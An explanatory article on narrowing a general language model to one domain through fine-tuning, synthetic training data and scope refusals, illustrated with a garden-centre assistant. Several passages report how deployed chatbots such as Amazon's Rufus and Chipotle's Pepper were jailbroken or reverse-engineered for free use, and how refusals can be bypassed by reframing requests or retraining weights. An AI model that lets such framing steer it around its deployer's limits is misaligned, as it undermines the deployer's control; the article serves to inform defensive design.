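# Fine-tuning a general language model for a single domain, and the risks of relying on refusals to keep it there

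## What it means to narrow a general language model

A large language model is a program that produces text. The models that companies rent or download today are general, so the same model can write code, translate letters, explain tax rules and draft poems. Many businesses that build on such a model want only a small part of this. A bank wants answers about its accounts, and a shop wants help for shoppers. Scoping means making a general model answer requests inside one domain and refuse all others. The domain is the set of subjects and tasks that the deployer (the company that puts the model in front of users) wants it to handle. A general model that has been scoped, by any method, is called a narrowed model.

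### How a general model comes about

Developers build a general model in stages. In pretraining, they run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. A model at this stage continues text and does little else. In their essay on scoping, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues recall that early models often responded to a question with a list of similar questions. To get an answer, the user had to type a few example questions with answers, then add their own question and leave its answer blank.

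Next, in instruction tuning, the developers train the model on pairs of an instruction and a good reply, which teaches it to follow instructions and take turns in a conversation. Then comes safety training, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people pick the better of two replies, the developers train a second model to predict those choices, and they adjust the language model so that its replies score higher with the second model. Safety training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests, such as one for a bomb recipe, but not to keep to one domain. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) observes that models that avoid harmful content will still respond to almost any question, relevant or not.

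Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. The most common form in scoping is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses pairs of requests and desired replies, much as instruction tuning does, but with pairs that the deployer has chosen. Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and computing, so many deployers train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead. The adapter adds a correction to some of the model's weight matrices, and each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 adapter trains only a 4,096-by-16 matrix and a 16-by-4,096 matrix, which together have about 131,000 numbers. The original weights stay fixed, so anyone who holds them still has the general model.

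A system prompt is the deployer's standing instructions, placed before the user's messages, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Yunis and colleagues tried one that begins "You are an assistant who only answers requests related to Sentiment Analysis" (judging whether, for instance, a film review is favourable) and tells the model to answer everything else with "I cannot answer that." A system prompt's weakness is that the model processes it together with the user's messages, and Delcourt and colleagues point out that any later fragment of text can outweigh it.

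A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request. The model generates it token by token, like any other reply. In a scope refusal, the model declines because the request is off topic, whether or not it is dangerous.

### A garden-centre assistant

Suppose a garden centre puts an assistant on its website. The assistant's domain is plant care, products, orders and opening hours. It receives four requests.

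| Request | Kind | What the garden centre wants |
|---|---|---|
| Why are the leaves on my tomato plants curling? | In the domain | An answer |
| Write a Python script that sorts a list of names. | Off topic | A scope refusal |
| My neighbour's tree roots cracked my wall. How much does he owe me? | Near miss | A scope refusal, perhaps with an offer to help with the tree |
| My child has just eaten foxglove. What do I do? | Safety exception | Advice to call the emergency services or a poison centre at once |

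The Python request is easy to classify. The question about the wall is a near-miss request, one that is off topic but contains much of the domain's subject matter. It mentions a tree and roots, but the customer wants legal advice. A filter that looked for gardening words would let it through. A stricter filter might catch it but also block questions about sick trees, which is over-refusal, or refusing requests the model should have answered.

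A safety exception is an off-topic request that must still get a useful reply. For example, the garden centre may well sell foxglove, a common garden plant that is also a heart poison. Treating a poisoned child is outside the garden centre's business, so a model that applied its scope too strictly would reply that it cannot answer a request for help.

### The formal definition

Yunis and colleagues divide all possible requests into the relevant ones and everything else. A perfectly scoped model returns a normal reply to any relevant request and a rejection to any other. To turn this into a goal for training, they take a model f with weights θ and look for an update Δ to those weights. A function g inspects the model's reply and returns 0 if the model answered and 1 if it refused. Another function, h, scores the quality of a reply from 0 to 1. Write a for a request from the accepted tasks,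 r for a request from the rejected tasks, and E for the average over many requests. The update should then

- minimise E[g(f(a; θ+Δ))], the share of accepted requests that the model refuses;
- maximise E[g(f(r; θ+Δ))], the share of rejected requests that it refuses;
- maximise E[h(a, f(a; θ+Δ))], the quality of its replies to accepted requests.

For example, if the garden centre tests the assistant on 100 questions from its domain and 100 from outside it, and the assistant answers 96 of the first set and refuses 90 of the second, its acceptance rate is 96% and its refusal rate is 90%. Neither rate means much alone. A model that refuses everything has a refusal rate of 100%. A model that tells every customer to water the plant has an acceptance rate of 100% but is useless, so the definition needs a separate term for answer quality. The definition doesn't specify how to weigh these goals against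 each other, so the garden centre has to make a business decision about how many tomato growers it will turn away to stop one more programmer.

The definition resembles one a researcher might write for safety refusals, but Yunis and colleagues stress a difference in proportion. Scoping requires a model to refuse a much larger set of requests than it answers, whereas safety training requires the reverse. The garden centre can describe what it sells but cannot list everything else that a person might type. Any set of refusal examples therefore covers only a small part of what the model should refuse, and the model has to extend the refusal to kinds of request it never met in training. In an example from the longer version of their paper, a model meant to judge film reviews has seen examples of refusing to summarise a news article, and should then also refuse to write a sandwich recipe. Their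 experiments suggest that fine-tuning can achieve much of this generalisation and that a system prompt alone is not enough.

Under a literal reading of the definition, the model should also refuse the foxglove question. A deployer who doesn't want this has to anticipate such emergencies and include them in the accepted tasks before training starts.

### Why deployers want a narrower model

Shopping assistants sometimes answer questions that have nothing to do with shopping. In March 2026 a user on X showed Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, working through a question about turning readings from touch sensors into digital data for a robot. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken*, the formula in the reply was correct. When the outlet tested Rufus itself, the assistant discussed the architectural differences between x86 and ARM, two families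 of computer chip, on the first try. It also began to answer whether the AI bubble would burst but broke off, and the outlet's other attempts failed. A month later, reporters for CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) reproduced the misuse of Amazon's bot that people had been posting online. The posted examples included code for the Fibonacci sequence and a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese.

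Some of this may be on topic. A reader of Tom's Hardware objected that comparing x86 and ARM means comparing two types of product, which is what a shopping assistant is for. Amazon advertises that the assistant, which it renamed Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, can describe the weather in Rome in April and pick out groceries for a favourite pasta recipe, so the bolognese may also be within its domain. The Fibonacci code is harder to defend. The assistant can handle such a wide range of requests because Amazon runs it on general models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and its own Nova, alongside a custom model with knowledge of the store.

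The evidence on the restaurant chain Chipotle is contradictory. Screenshots that seemed to show its ordering bot, Pepper, writing code spread widely in the spring of 2026. A company spokeswoman told CIO in April that the viral post was Photoshopped, and that Pepper neither used generative AI nor could code. But Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported in June that Pepper did write Python, that one developer reverse-engineered the connection behind its chat window, that another added it to an open-source coding tool under the name ChipotlAI Max, and that Chipotle then changed its product to block them. The evidence on Amazon is stronger because reporters saw the behaviour themselves.

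Cost is the first reason given in these stories. Providers typically charge by the token. Nik Kale, of the Coalition for Secure AI, told CIO that a question about an order or opening hours uses 200 to 300 tokens, while a request for code easily uses more than 2,000 and costs roughly ten times as much. If that is right, five such requests in every hundred sessions would make up about a third of the bill, which is consistent with an analyst's estimate in the same article that 5–8% of traffic could account for a quarter or more of spending. Others whom CIO interviewed were less worried. One doubted that many people would bother when free chatbots are so easy to find, and Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner noted that most large organisations pay a flat rate or run their own models. Small firms are less able to absorb the cost. In *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder*, Vo (2026) puts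 her losses at tens of thousands of dollars in a year, partly because people used her AI tool for product managers to make maps for the video games Roblox and Fortnite. But much of what she describes is organised fraud involving free trials and resold promotional codes, and refusing off-topic requests would stop only some of it.

A single conversation can damage a company's reputation. In January 2024, a frustrated customer got the delivery company DPD's chatbot to swear, write poetry about its own uselessness and call DPD the "worst delivery firm in the world". His post about it had 1.3 million views when TIME reported the story.

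Liability is a more serious concern, and narrowing addresses only part of it. The CFPB (2023), the US consumer finance regulator, warned banks that chatbots must comply with the same federal consumer laws as the processes they replace. A company that is responsible for what its bot says has good reason to keep the bot away from subjects outside its expertise. A reporter for The Information found that the website bot of Glean, which makes search software, would give medical and legal advice about a guest's injury at a party, and that another software firm's bot would discuss doses of magic mushrooms. Scope refusals would have prevented both, but they would not have stopped the support bot of the coding tool Cursor from misinforming customers about the company's own product, as Fortune reported it did.

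*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) gives two reasons why software built on language models is hard to test: users can type anything, and one request may have many correct answers, so a tester cannot simply compare the output with a key. A narrow domain makes the answers easier to judge, because the garden centre needs experts on tomatoes and delivery dates but not on tax. Customers can still type anything, though, so the tester also has to check whether the model refuses requests outside the domain.

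Some deployers also want a model with fewer dangerous abilities. A garden centre, for example, does not need an assistant that can write malicious software. Delcourt and colleagues borrow the information security principle of blocking everything by default and permitting only the few things the organisation needs, instead of listing dangers one at a time. Refusals can make a model follow that principle, but they do not remove its dangerous abilities.

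### Refusing and being unable

If a customer asks the garden-centre assistant for a Python script, a model that declines to write one looks the same as a model that cannot. The function g in the formal definition depends only on replies, so a refusal rate of 100% is compatible with either. The difference shows when someone tries to get around the refusal. A customer may use a story or a task to make the request look like part of the domain, for example by asking for a script that sorts seed packets by name. Someone with access to the weights may remove the adapter or retrain the model. If the model was only declining, the ability is still there to find, and Delcourt and colleagues cite extensive research in which people recovered harmful knowledge that fine-tuned models had kept from pretraining. If the model is unable, the same attempt gets a poor script or none. The difference may hardly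 matter for the garden centre's bill, but for a dangerous ability it determines how much a risk assessment can rely on the narrowing.

A deployer can narrow a model in three broad ways. It can train refusals, usually by SFT on examples of requests to answer and requests to decline. It can add outside checks, such as a separate classifier that sorts requests before they reach the model, or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations while it processes a request. Or it can try to remove abilities, either by unlearning, which is training meant to delete particular knowledge, or by starting from a small model that never had them. An analyst at the research firm Forrester recommended small, specialised models to CIO's readers, though she called hosting and securing one's own the most expensive option. Delcourt and colleagues doubt that unlearning suits companies that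 build on somebody else's general model, because they may be unable to modify its knowledge. Trained refusals and outside checks are easier to obtain, and a deployer can combine them, but the model would still be able to write the script.

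## Generating synthetic training data for one domain

Fine-tuning a model for one domain takes thousands of example requests with good replies, and few businesses have them. The garden centre has care sheets, product pages and a delivery policy, but no file of customers' questions with approved answers. It can use another language model, the teacher, to write both the questions and the answers. It then trains the student model on this synthetic data.

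In an early version of the method, one model generated the training data and was then trained on it. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with a pool of 175 handwritten tasks. At each step they showed the language model GPT-3 eight tasks from the pool, six by people and two by GPT-3, and had it write new ones. They added a new task only if its wording differed enough from every task already in the pool. This produced 52,445 instructions. Training GPT-3 on this output raised its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of a model that OpenAI had trained with human annotations.

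One of the researchers checked 200 samples of the data and found a correct answer in only 58% of them. Wang and colleagues argue that faulty examples can still teach a model to follow instructions, which is plausible for GPT-3, since it could barely follow any. A current model already can, so a faulty pair about foxgloves would teach it only the error. Domain pipelines therefore tie each answer to a source document.

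### From documents to training pairs

*Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (Bashir, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process for German law, and most of the steps would suit a garden centre. The researchers started with four bodies of law, including the Civil Code, and stored each section with the name of the law and the section number, so that anyone could trace an answer to its source. The garden centre would do the same with its pages. It should first remove last year's delivery charges, because the teacher model would also generate answers that state those as fact.

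The next step is to list the topics and the people who ask about them. *It's All Training* (2026), which presents a synthetic corpus from the company PleIAs, reports that a single large model, prompted with rotating instructions, produced a narrow range of phrasings. The developers instead fine-tuned a separate model to write questions, and for each question they drew six properties at random: type, complexity, user profile, kind of result, language and style. The garden centre could combine topics such as watering, pests and returns with users such as a first-time gardener, a landscaper who orders in bulk and someone whose parcel is late.

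The teacher then writes questions and answers. Bashir and colleagues prompt for four levels of difficulty. The easiest questions ask what a section of the law provides. Questions at the second level use a client's words and don't name the law. For example, a sole heir might ask whether he must wait for the court before he can have his late brother's belongings. Third-level questions describe a short scenario, and the hardest need two or more sections to answer. Every answer must rely only on the supplied text and cite it. A hard question for the garden centre might need both a care sheet and the delivery policy: "I'm away for two weeks after my fuchsias arrive. Should I delay the order?"

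A reviewer model checks each pair against the source text. It discards the pair if the text cannot answer the question, if the text does not support the whole answer, or if the pair repeats another from the same passage. In the German project, 23,905 of 31,777 pairs passed. Most of the rejected pairs were easy questions, where paraphrases are common, and the reviewer kept all 441 pairs that combined several sections. Bashir and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer removes noise without suppressing the rare hard questions, but it could also mean that the reviewer is bad at judging hard questions. The check also cannot find errors in the source, such as a care sheet that gives the wrong month for pruning.

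Near-duplicates can also come from different documents. Wang and colleagues filtered their instructions by ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They kept a new instruction only if it scored below 0.7 against every existing one. For example, "How often should I water a fuchsia in a pot?" and "How often should I water a fuchsia in winter?" have ten and nine words and share eight in order, which gives a score of 16/19, or 0.84. The filter would drop one of them, although their answers differ. It would keep "When does my potted fuchsia need a drink?", which only rewords the first question. A comparison of embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, would probably catch the rewording but might still treat the pot and winter questions as duplicates.

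Finally, the deployer sets some pairs aside for testing. Bashir and colleagues split by source passage, so that all pairs from one section of a law land on the same side. With made-up numbers, the garden centre's pipeline might look like this:

| Step | Pairs removed | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| 400 documents, 10 questions each | – | 4,000 |
| Source check: 15% fail | 600 | 3,400 |
| Duplicate filter: 20% of the rest | 680 | 2,720 |
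| Test set: a fifth, from 80 of the documents | 544 | 2,176 for training |

About seven pairs per document pass the filters. If the garden centre drew its test pairs at random, almost every test question would come from a document the model had also trained on, and the score would be misleadingly high.

However, a test on unseen documents cannot show whether the model has memorised the shop's facts. *It's All Training* gives the example of a model that trains on articles about elephants and does not learn about giraffes. The 544 pairs are a fair test if the assistant receives the relevant page with the question, or if the question needs only general gardening knowledge. To test memory, the garden centre needs new questions about the 320 training documents.

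### Results in law and telecommunications

Bashir and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on two sets of pairs. One was the graded and reviewed set, and the other contained pairs that GPT-4 wrote when given a passage and a single simple prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers to open questions that GPT-4.1 marked as correct.

| Student | Training data | Civil Code questions | Questions on legal web documents |
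|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 39.2 | 43.0 |
| | Simple pairs | 37.6 | 35.4 |
| | Graded, reviewed pairs | 59.2 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 36.8 | 38.7 |
| | Simple pairs | 46.6 | 41.8 |
| | Graded, reviewed pairs | 76.4 | 54.5 |

The simple pairs made Llama worse on both tests. With the graded pairs, Gemma narrowly beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, on the Civil Code (76.4 to 74.7) but scored far lower on the web documents (54.5 to 77.2). The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the graded questions from that of the reviewer, because the simple pairs weren't reviewed. Gemma's gain of 40 points on the Civil Code can't come from memorised answers, since no section in the test appeared in the training pairs. The Code was probably in Gemma's pretraining data, and the pairs probably taught it to use that knowledge and to answer in the form that the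 grader scored highly.

The gains in telecommunications are smaller. *It's All Training* describes turning about 93 million tokens of Wikipedia articles and technical standards into 460 million synthetic tokens, then fine-tuning a very small model (600 million weights) on them. The model's accuracy on TeleQnA, a set of telecoms questions, rose from 41.6% to 56.7%. Much of the improvement was in details of 5G and in acronyms, which the model had previously expanded in plausible but wrong ways.

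### Question-and-answer pairs or rewritten documents

Question-and-answer pairs suit SFT. A deployer can also use the teacher to turn the deployer's own documents into many new ones, then train the student to predict the new text, as in pretraining. This method, called continued pretraining, is meant to store the documents' contents in the student's weights.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, showed why the documents need rewriting. They wanted Llama 3 8B to answer multiple-choice questions from memory about 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens. Training on the original texts made the model worse. Paraphrases helped, but each further batch added little. Their method, EntiGraph, has a model list the people, places and concepts in a text and then write about the relations within each pair or triple of them. Training on the 455 million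 tokens it produced raised accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%.

Such rewriting is not supposed to add facts, and Yang and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain why it helps anyway. In the model, knowledge consists of links between entities, and the source states any given link with probability p. Each synthetic document picks two entities at random. If a chain of stated links connects them, the document states the direct link, and the student memorises it. After t documents, the share of links that the student knows is roughly

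p + C · (1 − Σₖ μ(k) · (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here C depends on how many pairs a chain connects, and μ(k) is the share of links that fill in at rate aₖ. The sum shrinks as t grows, so knowledge rises quickly at first and then slowly approaches a limit. At the garden centre, one page may state that fuchsias need moist compost and another that vermiculite holds water. A synthetic document can join the two facts, but it cannot supply the price of vermiculite if no page gives it.

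Two later studies compared rewritten documents with question-and-answer pairs, using equal amounts of generated text. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), a model first proposes ways to study a document, such as analogies or links to other knowledge, and then applies each one. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses seven fixed prompts to generate texts such as a mind map, a case study and a discussion between two readers. The table gives the percentage of questions that the students answered correctly without seeing the documents.

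| Training text | Lin and colleagues: obscure Wikipedia facts | Tang and colleagues: Wikipedia passages | Tang and colleagues: long articles and stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 31.3 | 39.3 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 86.9 | – |
| Question-and-answer pairs | 47.9 | 89.6 | 52.3 |
| EntiGraph | – | – | 56.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 90.3 | 51.8 |
| SPA's seven prompts | – | 91.3 | 57.0 |

Plain pairs come within two points of the best method on the Wikipedia passages. Lin and colleagues found that adding more pairs eventually stops helping, whereas Active Reading kept improving results up to 4 billion words. But Active Reading did slightly worse than the pairs on the long articles, so its advantage depends on the documents. SPA's lead is small, and its developers ran the comparison.

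These methods also need a lot of text. For the Wikipedia passages, Tang and colleagues generated 4,000 times as many tokens as the originals contained. A cheaper alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the original Llama with retrieval got 60.4% of the questions right, while the trained model got 56.2% without retrieval and 62.6% with it. A garden centre whose prices change every week would do better with retrieval, and could use its 2,176 pairs to teach the assistant to answer from a page in its prompt.

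### Choosing one teacher or several

A stronger teacher usually costs more, and the evidence on whether it is worth the money is mixed. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a student model that learned to write proofs about computer code. It scored 39% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the teacher and 15% with the lighter o4-mini. In Tang and colleagues' tests on long articles, pairs from GPT-4 Turbo led to 53.0% accuracy and pairs from the much cheaper gpt-oss-120b led to 47.5%. Using the seven SPA prompts with gpt-oss-120b raised accuracy to 52.3%, which closed most of the gap.

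Small students may even learn more from smaller teachers, according to *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025). *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) proposes that, for each question, the student train on whichever correct answer is easiest for it to learn. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) recommends a teacher from the student's own model family, and reports that this mattered more than going from 10,000 to 25,000 examples, which added only 0.21 points. These findings are consistent if a strong teacher matters mainly where weaker ones get the answers wrong. Weaker teachers can answer questions about watering correctly, so the garden centre could try two teachers on a few hundred pairs before it pays for 4,000.

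A deployer can also divide the work among several teachers. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, had language models answer about 15,000 questions that already had human answers. One Llama 3.1 model wrote all the answers in the single-source data, while four models from different developers shared them in the multi-source data. They built both datasets with small teachers (5–15 billion weights), medium ones (50–150 billion) and large ones (over 400 billion). They then trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on the small teachers' data and for Llama 3.1 70B on the data from all three sizes. They also trained versions on the human answers.

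Training on a single source made the students' output less varied. One measure was perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. The original 8B model's mean perplexity was 1.30 on its own answers, 1.26 on the single-source student's, 1.38 on the multi-source student's, and 2.68 on those of the student trained on human data. Using several teachers therefore preserved some variety, but far less than using human data.

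Schaffelder and Gatt also sent the students harmful questions combined with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model past its refusals. A Llama 70B model rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and for quality, and responses that scored at least 4 on both scales fell into what they call the danger zone. About 39% of the 8B models' responses did. The student with one small teacher produced 36.3% of these dangerous responses, compared with 25% if they were split evenly among the four versions (single-source, multi-source, human data and no training). Among the 70B models, the student with one small teacher produced 44.2% of the dangerous responses. Students trained on human data lost their refusals too, but their harmful replies were more often of poor quality and so less useful to an attacker.

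The pattern reversed with larger teachers. The 70B student gave dangerous responses more often as its several teachers grew, and less often when its single teacher went from small to medium. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models from different developers may refuse in conflicting ways, which would make the student's refusals brittle. But the comparison varied more than the number of teachers. The single teacher was always a Llama, like the student, and the 8B student with one small teacher had trained on its own model's answers. The results are therefore a weak basis for choosing how many teachers to use, though they are a good reason to test for harmful replies after training on harmless data.

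### Faults in the generated text

When the teacher model gets a fact wrong, the student repeats the error just as confidently, however the customer phrases the question. If the teacher also wrote the test set, the test counts the error as correct. The source check is the main defence, and it should probably be done by a model from another family. Schaffelder and Gatt found that the original Llama models clearly preferred their own news summaries to those written by other models and by people. They tested judgments of quality rather than truth, but a model with the same habits as the teacher may well miss the same errors. Someone who knows plants should also read a random sample of the examples that pass.

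Signs of uniform phrasing in the training data include a student that opens every reply the same way, or that handles tidy questions well and misspelled ones badly. A deployer can measure the uniformity by compressing the data, because repetitive text shrinks more. In the comparison by Tang and colleagues, text from the seven SPA prompts shrank by a factor of 4.4, question-and-answer pairs by 9, and text from SEAL, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train the teacher, by 19. SEAL led when there was little data, but it soon levelled off at 74.2% on the Wikipedia passages, while SPA reached 91.3%. Varying the prompts, user profiles and teachers helps. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) likewise found that models learn new information better from varied versions of a document.

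Teachers also write questions that no customer would ask, such as "What does the second paragraph advise?" The simple prompt in the German project produced exam-style questions, such as which provision governs the inheritance of possession. A student can score well on a test full of these and still do badly with real messages. *EVE* (2026), which describes a model for Earth observation, adds a step in which a model rewrites each question so that it makes sense without the document. The garden centre can also compare its questions with old customer emails.

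### Invented answers after training on new facts

Correct training data can cause errors too. If the garden centre trains the model on pairs about its own new rose varieties, which are absent from the model's existing knowledge, the model may start to give wrong answers about other roses. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn unfamiliar facts much more slowly in fine-tuning than facts that match their existing knowledge, and that their tendency to invent answers rises linearly as they learn the unfamiliar facts.

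In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured how training a model on new facts affects its accuracy on facts it already knew. They asked the model each question repeatedly, with different sample questions in the prompt, and counted a fact as known if the model always got it right and as unknown if it never did. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other known facts. Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% while the model was learning the format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

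One explanation is that training always rewards an answer, so the model learns to answer even without grounds. Kaplan and colleagues found stronger evidence for another explanation, interference between similar facts. They made up places and taught the model which country each was in. When the names combined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena, learning a million new facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points. When the names were random codes, accuracy fell by at most 4 points. If the model had only learned to always answer, the type of name should have made no difference.

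In their account, the model stores each subject as a vector k, linked to an answer. A training step on a new subject changes the score of a possible answer for an old subject by about

η · A · (k_new · k_old)

where η is the learning rate, A depends on the answers, and the product in brackets measures how much the two subjects' vectors overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece. By the same reasoning, new roses should disturb old roses more than delivery terms. The garden centre can look for this by asking the same questions about common plants before and after training.

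The simplest remedy is to leave new facts out of the training pairs and supply them by retrieval. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites several studies that train only on what the model already knows. Kaplan and colleagues got a similar effect by training only the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens. The model learned the format and kept 93% accuracy on old facts, but learned only about 1% of the new ones.

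If the new facts have to go into the weights, the best-supported method is self-distillation. The developer saves a copy of the model after a first round of training on known facts, then continues training with a penalty for letting the model's predicted probabilities drift from the copy's. Training now minimises L_task + λ · L_distill, where L_task is the usual prediction error, L_distill is the drift and λ sets the drift's weight. This cut the drop in accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. When Kaplan and colleagues tried LoRA adapters of several ranks, accuracy on old facts ended close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Mixing old material into the training data helps only partly, according to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025).

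The training pairs can also show the model when not to answer. In the PleIAs corpus, a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model that sees only answerable questions learns to answer everything. When the developers asked their largest model about 600 Wikipedia subjects outside its training data, it declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web text. The garden centre could include pairs where the supplied page lacks the answer and the assistant offers to ask a member of staff.

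## Deciding what is off topic and writing the refusal examples

Training on pairs of plant questions and answers teaches the assistant what to say about fuchsias, but not what to do when someone asks for a Python script. The garden centre needs refusal examples for that, and it must first decide what the assistant should refuse. Some messages that the care sheets don't cover should not get the same refusal as the Python request, such as a question about an unusual roof terrace, a simple thank-you, or a message from a parent whose child has eaten foxglove.

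### Seven classes of request

| Class | Example | Wanted reply |
|---|---|---|
| In the domain | How far apart should I plant lavender? | An answer from the care sheet |
| In the domain, but not in the documents | Will this clematis survive on my windy roof terrace? | An admission that the pages don't cover it, and an offer to ask staff |
| Near miss | My neighbour's tree roots cracked my wall. How much does he owe me? | A scope refusal, with an offer to help with the tree |
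| Unrelated | Write a Python script that sorts a list of names. | A short scope refusal |
| Harmful | How can I kill my neighbour's hedge without him noticing? | A refusal that gives the harm as the reason |
| Small talk | Thanks, you've been a great help! | A friendly line |
| Safety exception | My child has just eaten foxglove. What do I do? | Advice to call the emergency services or a poison centre at once |

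Harmful requests, such as the hedge question, need their own refusal examples. The garden centre sells weedkiller, so it would make no sense to reply "I can only help with plants". The roof terrace question about the clematis and the cracked wall question about damages also need different replies, because staff can answer only the first.

Near misses are the hardest to label. *Don't Shoot The Breeze* (2026), which uses simulated conversations with Amazon's customer service, has separate labels for customers who leave customer service altogether and those who move to a different customer service matter, but counts both as off topic. At the garden centre, a customer who moves from a late parcel to black spot on roses has changed the topic but is still in the domain. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a test of whether models stay in their domain, gives the example of a children's nutrition bot asked about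 diagnosing diabetes in adults. The question is related to the bot's domain but outside it, and a bot for a diabetes clinic should answer it.

The label therefore depends on how the deployer describes the domain, and the garden centre should write that description before it writes any examples. It has to decide, for instance, whether the assistant discusses plants the shop doesn't sell or the legal height of a hedge. An easy way to test the description is to have two members of staff label the same hundred messages separately. Where they disagree, the description probably needs another sentence.

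### Forbidden topics and refusal by default

The garden centre could instead list forbidden topics, such as law, medicine and programming, but the list can't be complete, and someone will eventually ask for something it leaves out, such as a wedding speech.

Even a single forbidden topic covers more situations than its name suggests. In *CONSCENDI*, Sun, Nair and colleagues (2023) wrote seven or eight rules for each of three booking assistants, including one that told the restaurant assistant not to give information on promotions or discounts. They had a language model suggest different situations in which an assistant might break each rule, such as a customer asking about coupons, and generated conversations for each situation. They then trained separate models to spot violations and tested them on situations missing from the training data. The largest model was right in 93–96% of cases,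 compared with 77–86% when the training conversations came from the rules alone. Generating varied situations helps, but developers won't do it for topics they haven't listed.

A model that refuses by default doesn't need a list of off-topic subjects. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models lets companies restrict a model this way, by preventing it from producing content unrelated to their core use.

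A strict assistant can turn away customers with reasonable requests that nobody anticipated. If the garden centre's description covers plant care, products, orders and opening hours, the assistant might refuse to say whether the café has a wheelchair ramp. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that process images as well as text. Prompts that gave the model a persona to keep it to one subject often led it to reject questions about that subject. The garden centre can reduce these mistakes by reading a few weeks of refused messages and widening the description, though it will already have turned those customers away.

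### The safety exception as a design choice

The deployer has to choose which emergencies count as safety exceptions. At a minimum, these should include danger to human life. A garden centre might also include weedkiller in someone's eye or a cat that has chewed a lily, since it sells both weedkiller and lilies.

The garden centre then has to decide how much the assistant should say. Nobody there can check medical advice, so a short fixed text, approved by a qualified person, is safer than one the model composes. The instruction to call for help should come first, before any explanation of what the assistant can't do.

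Some hosted models come with a rule to refer people to emergency services when life is at risk. Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should do this even if it can't go into more detail. A garden centre that fine-tunes an open model can't assume that the model will do the same after training on hundreds of refusals.

Some questions also resemble the emergency exception but need a different response. "Is foxglove safe to grow where my toddler plays?" is a product question, and the assistant should answer it. "How much digoxin should my father take?" concerns a heart drug that comes from foxgloves, and the assistant should send the customer to a doctor or pharmacist. If the training set includes the example of the poisoned child but no questions like these, the model may learn to send the emergency text whenever a customer mentions foxglove and a relative.

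### CantTalkAboutThis and the trouble with synthetic distractors

In *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024), Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues at Nvidia built a dataset to teach models to stay on topic throughout a conversation. They chose nine domains, including banking, health and travel, and used GPT-4 Turbo to write 60 scenarios for each, such as booking an eye test. For each scenario, GPT-4 Turbo also wrote a topical instruction, which is a system prompt that sets out what the bot may discuss, how the conversation should run and what to avoid.

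A model then generated two on-topic conversations per scenario, 1,080 in all, averaging about 20 messages each. Finally, the model wrote five distractors for each conversation and chose where to insert them. Distractors are user messages meant to draw the bot off topic. After the bot confirms a flight booking, for example, the user might ask how to get a pilot's licence. The intended reply was always "I am sorry! I can only answer questions related to the scenario."

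The researchers made one version of the data with GPT-4 Turbo and another with the open model Mixtral. They used the data to train LoRA adapters for an Nvidia model with 43 billion weights and for Llama 3 8B. They kept the banking conversations out of training to test the models on a new domain. Two experts also wrote distractors by hand for 20 of the banking conversations. The table gives percentages.

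| Model | Synthetic distractors declined (GPT-4 version) | Human distractors declined | On-topic messages answered (human test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.0 | 52.5 | 99.7 |
| Mixtral | 47.3 | 5.0 | 100 |
| Nvidia 43B, before this training | 22.9 | 10.1 | 99.1 |
| Nvidia 43B, GPT-4 data | 99.2 | 74.7 | 99.5 |
| Nvidia 43B, Mixtral data | 99.8 | 94.9 | 96.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, Mixtral data | – | 81.0 | 99.5 |

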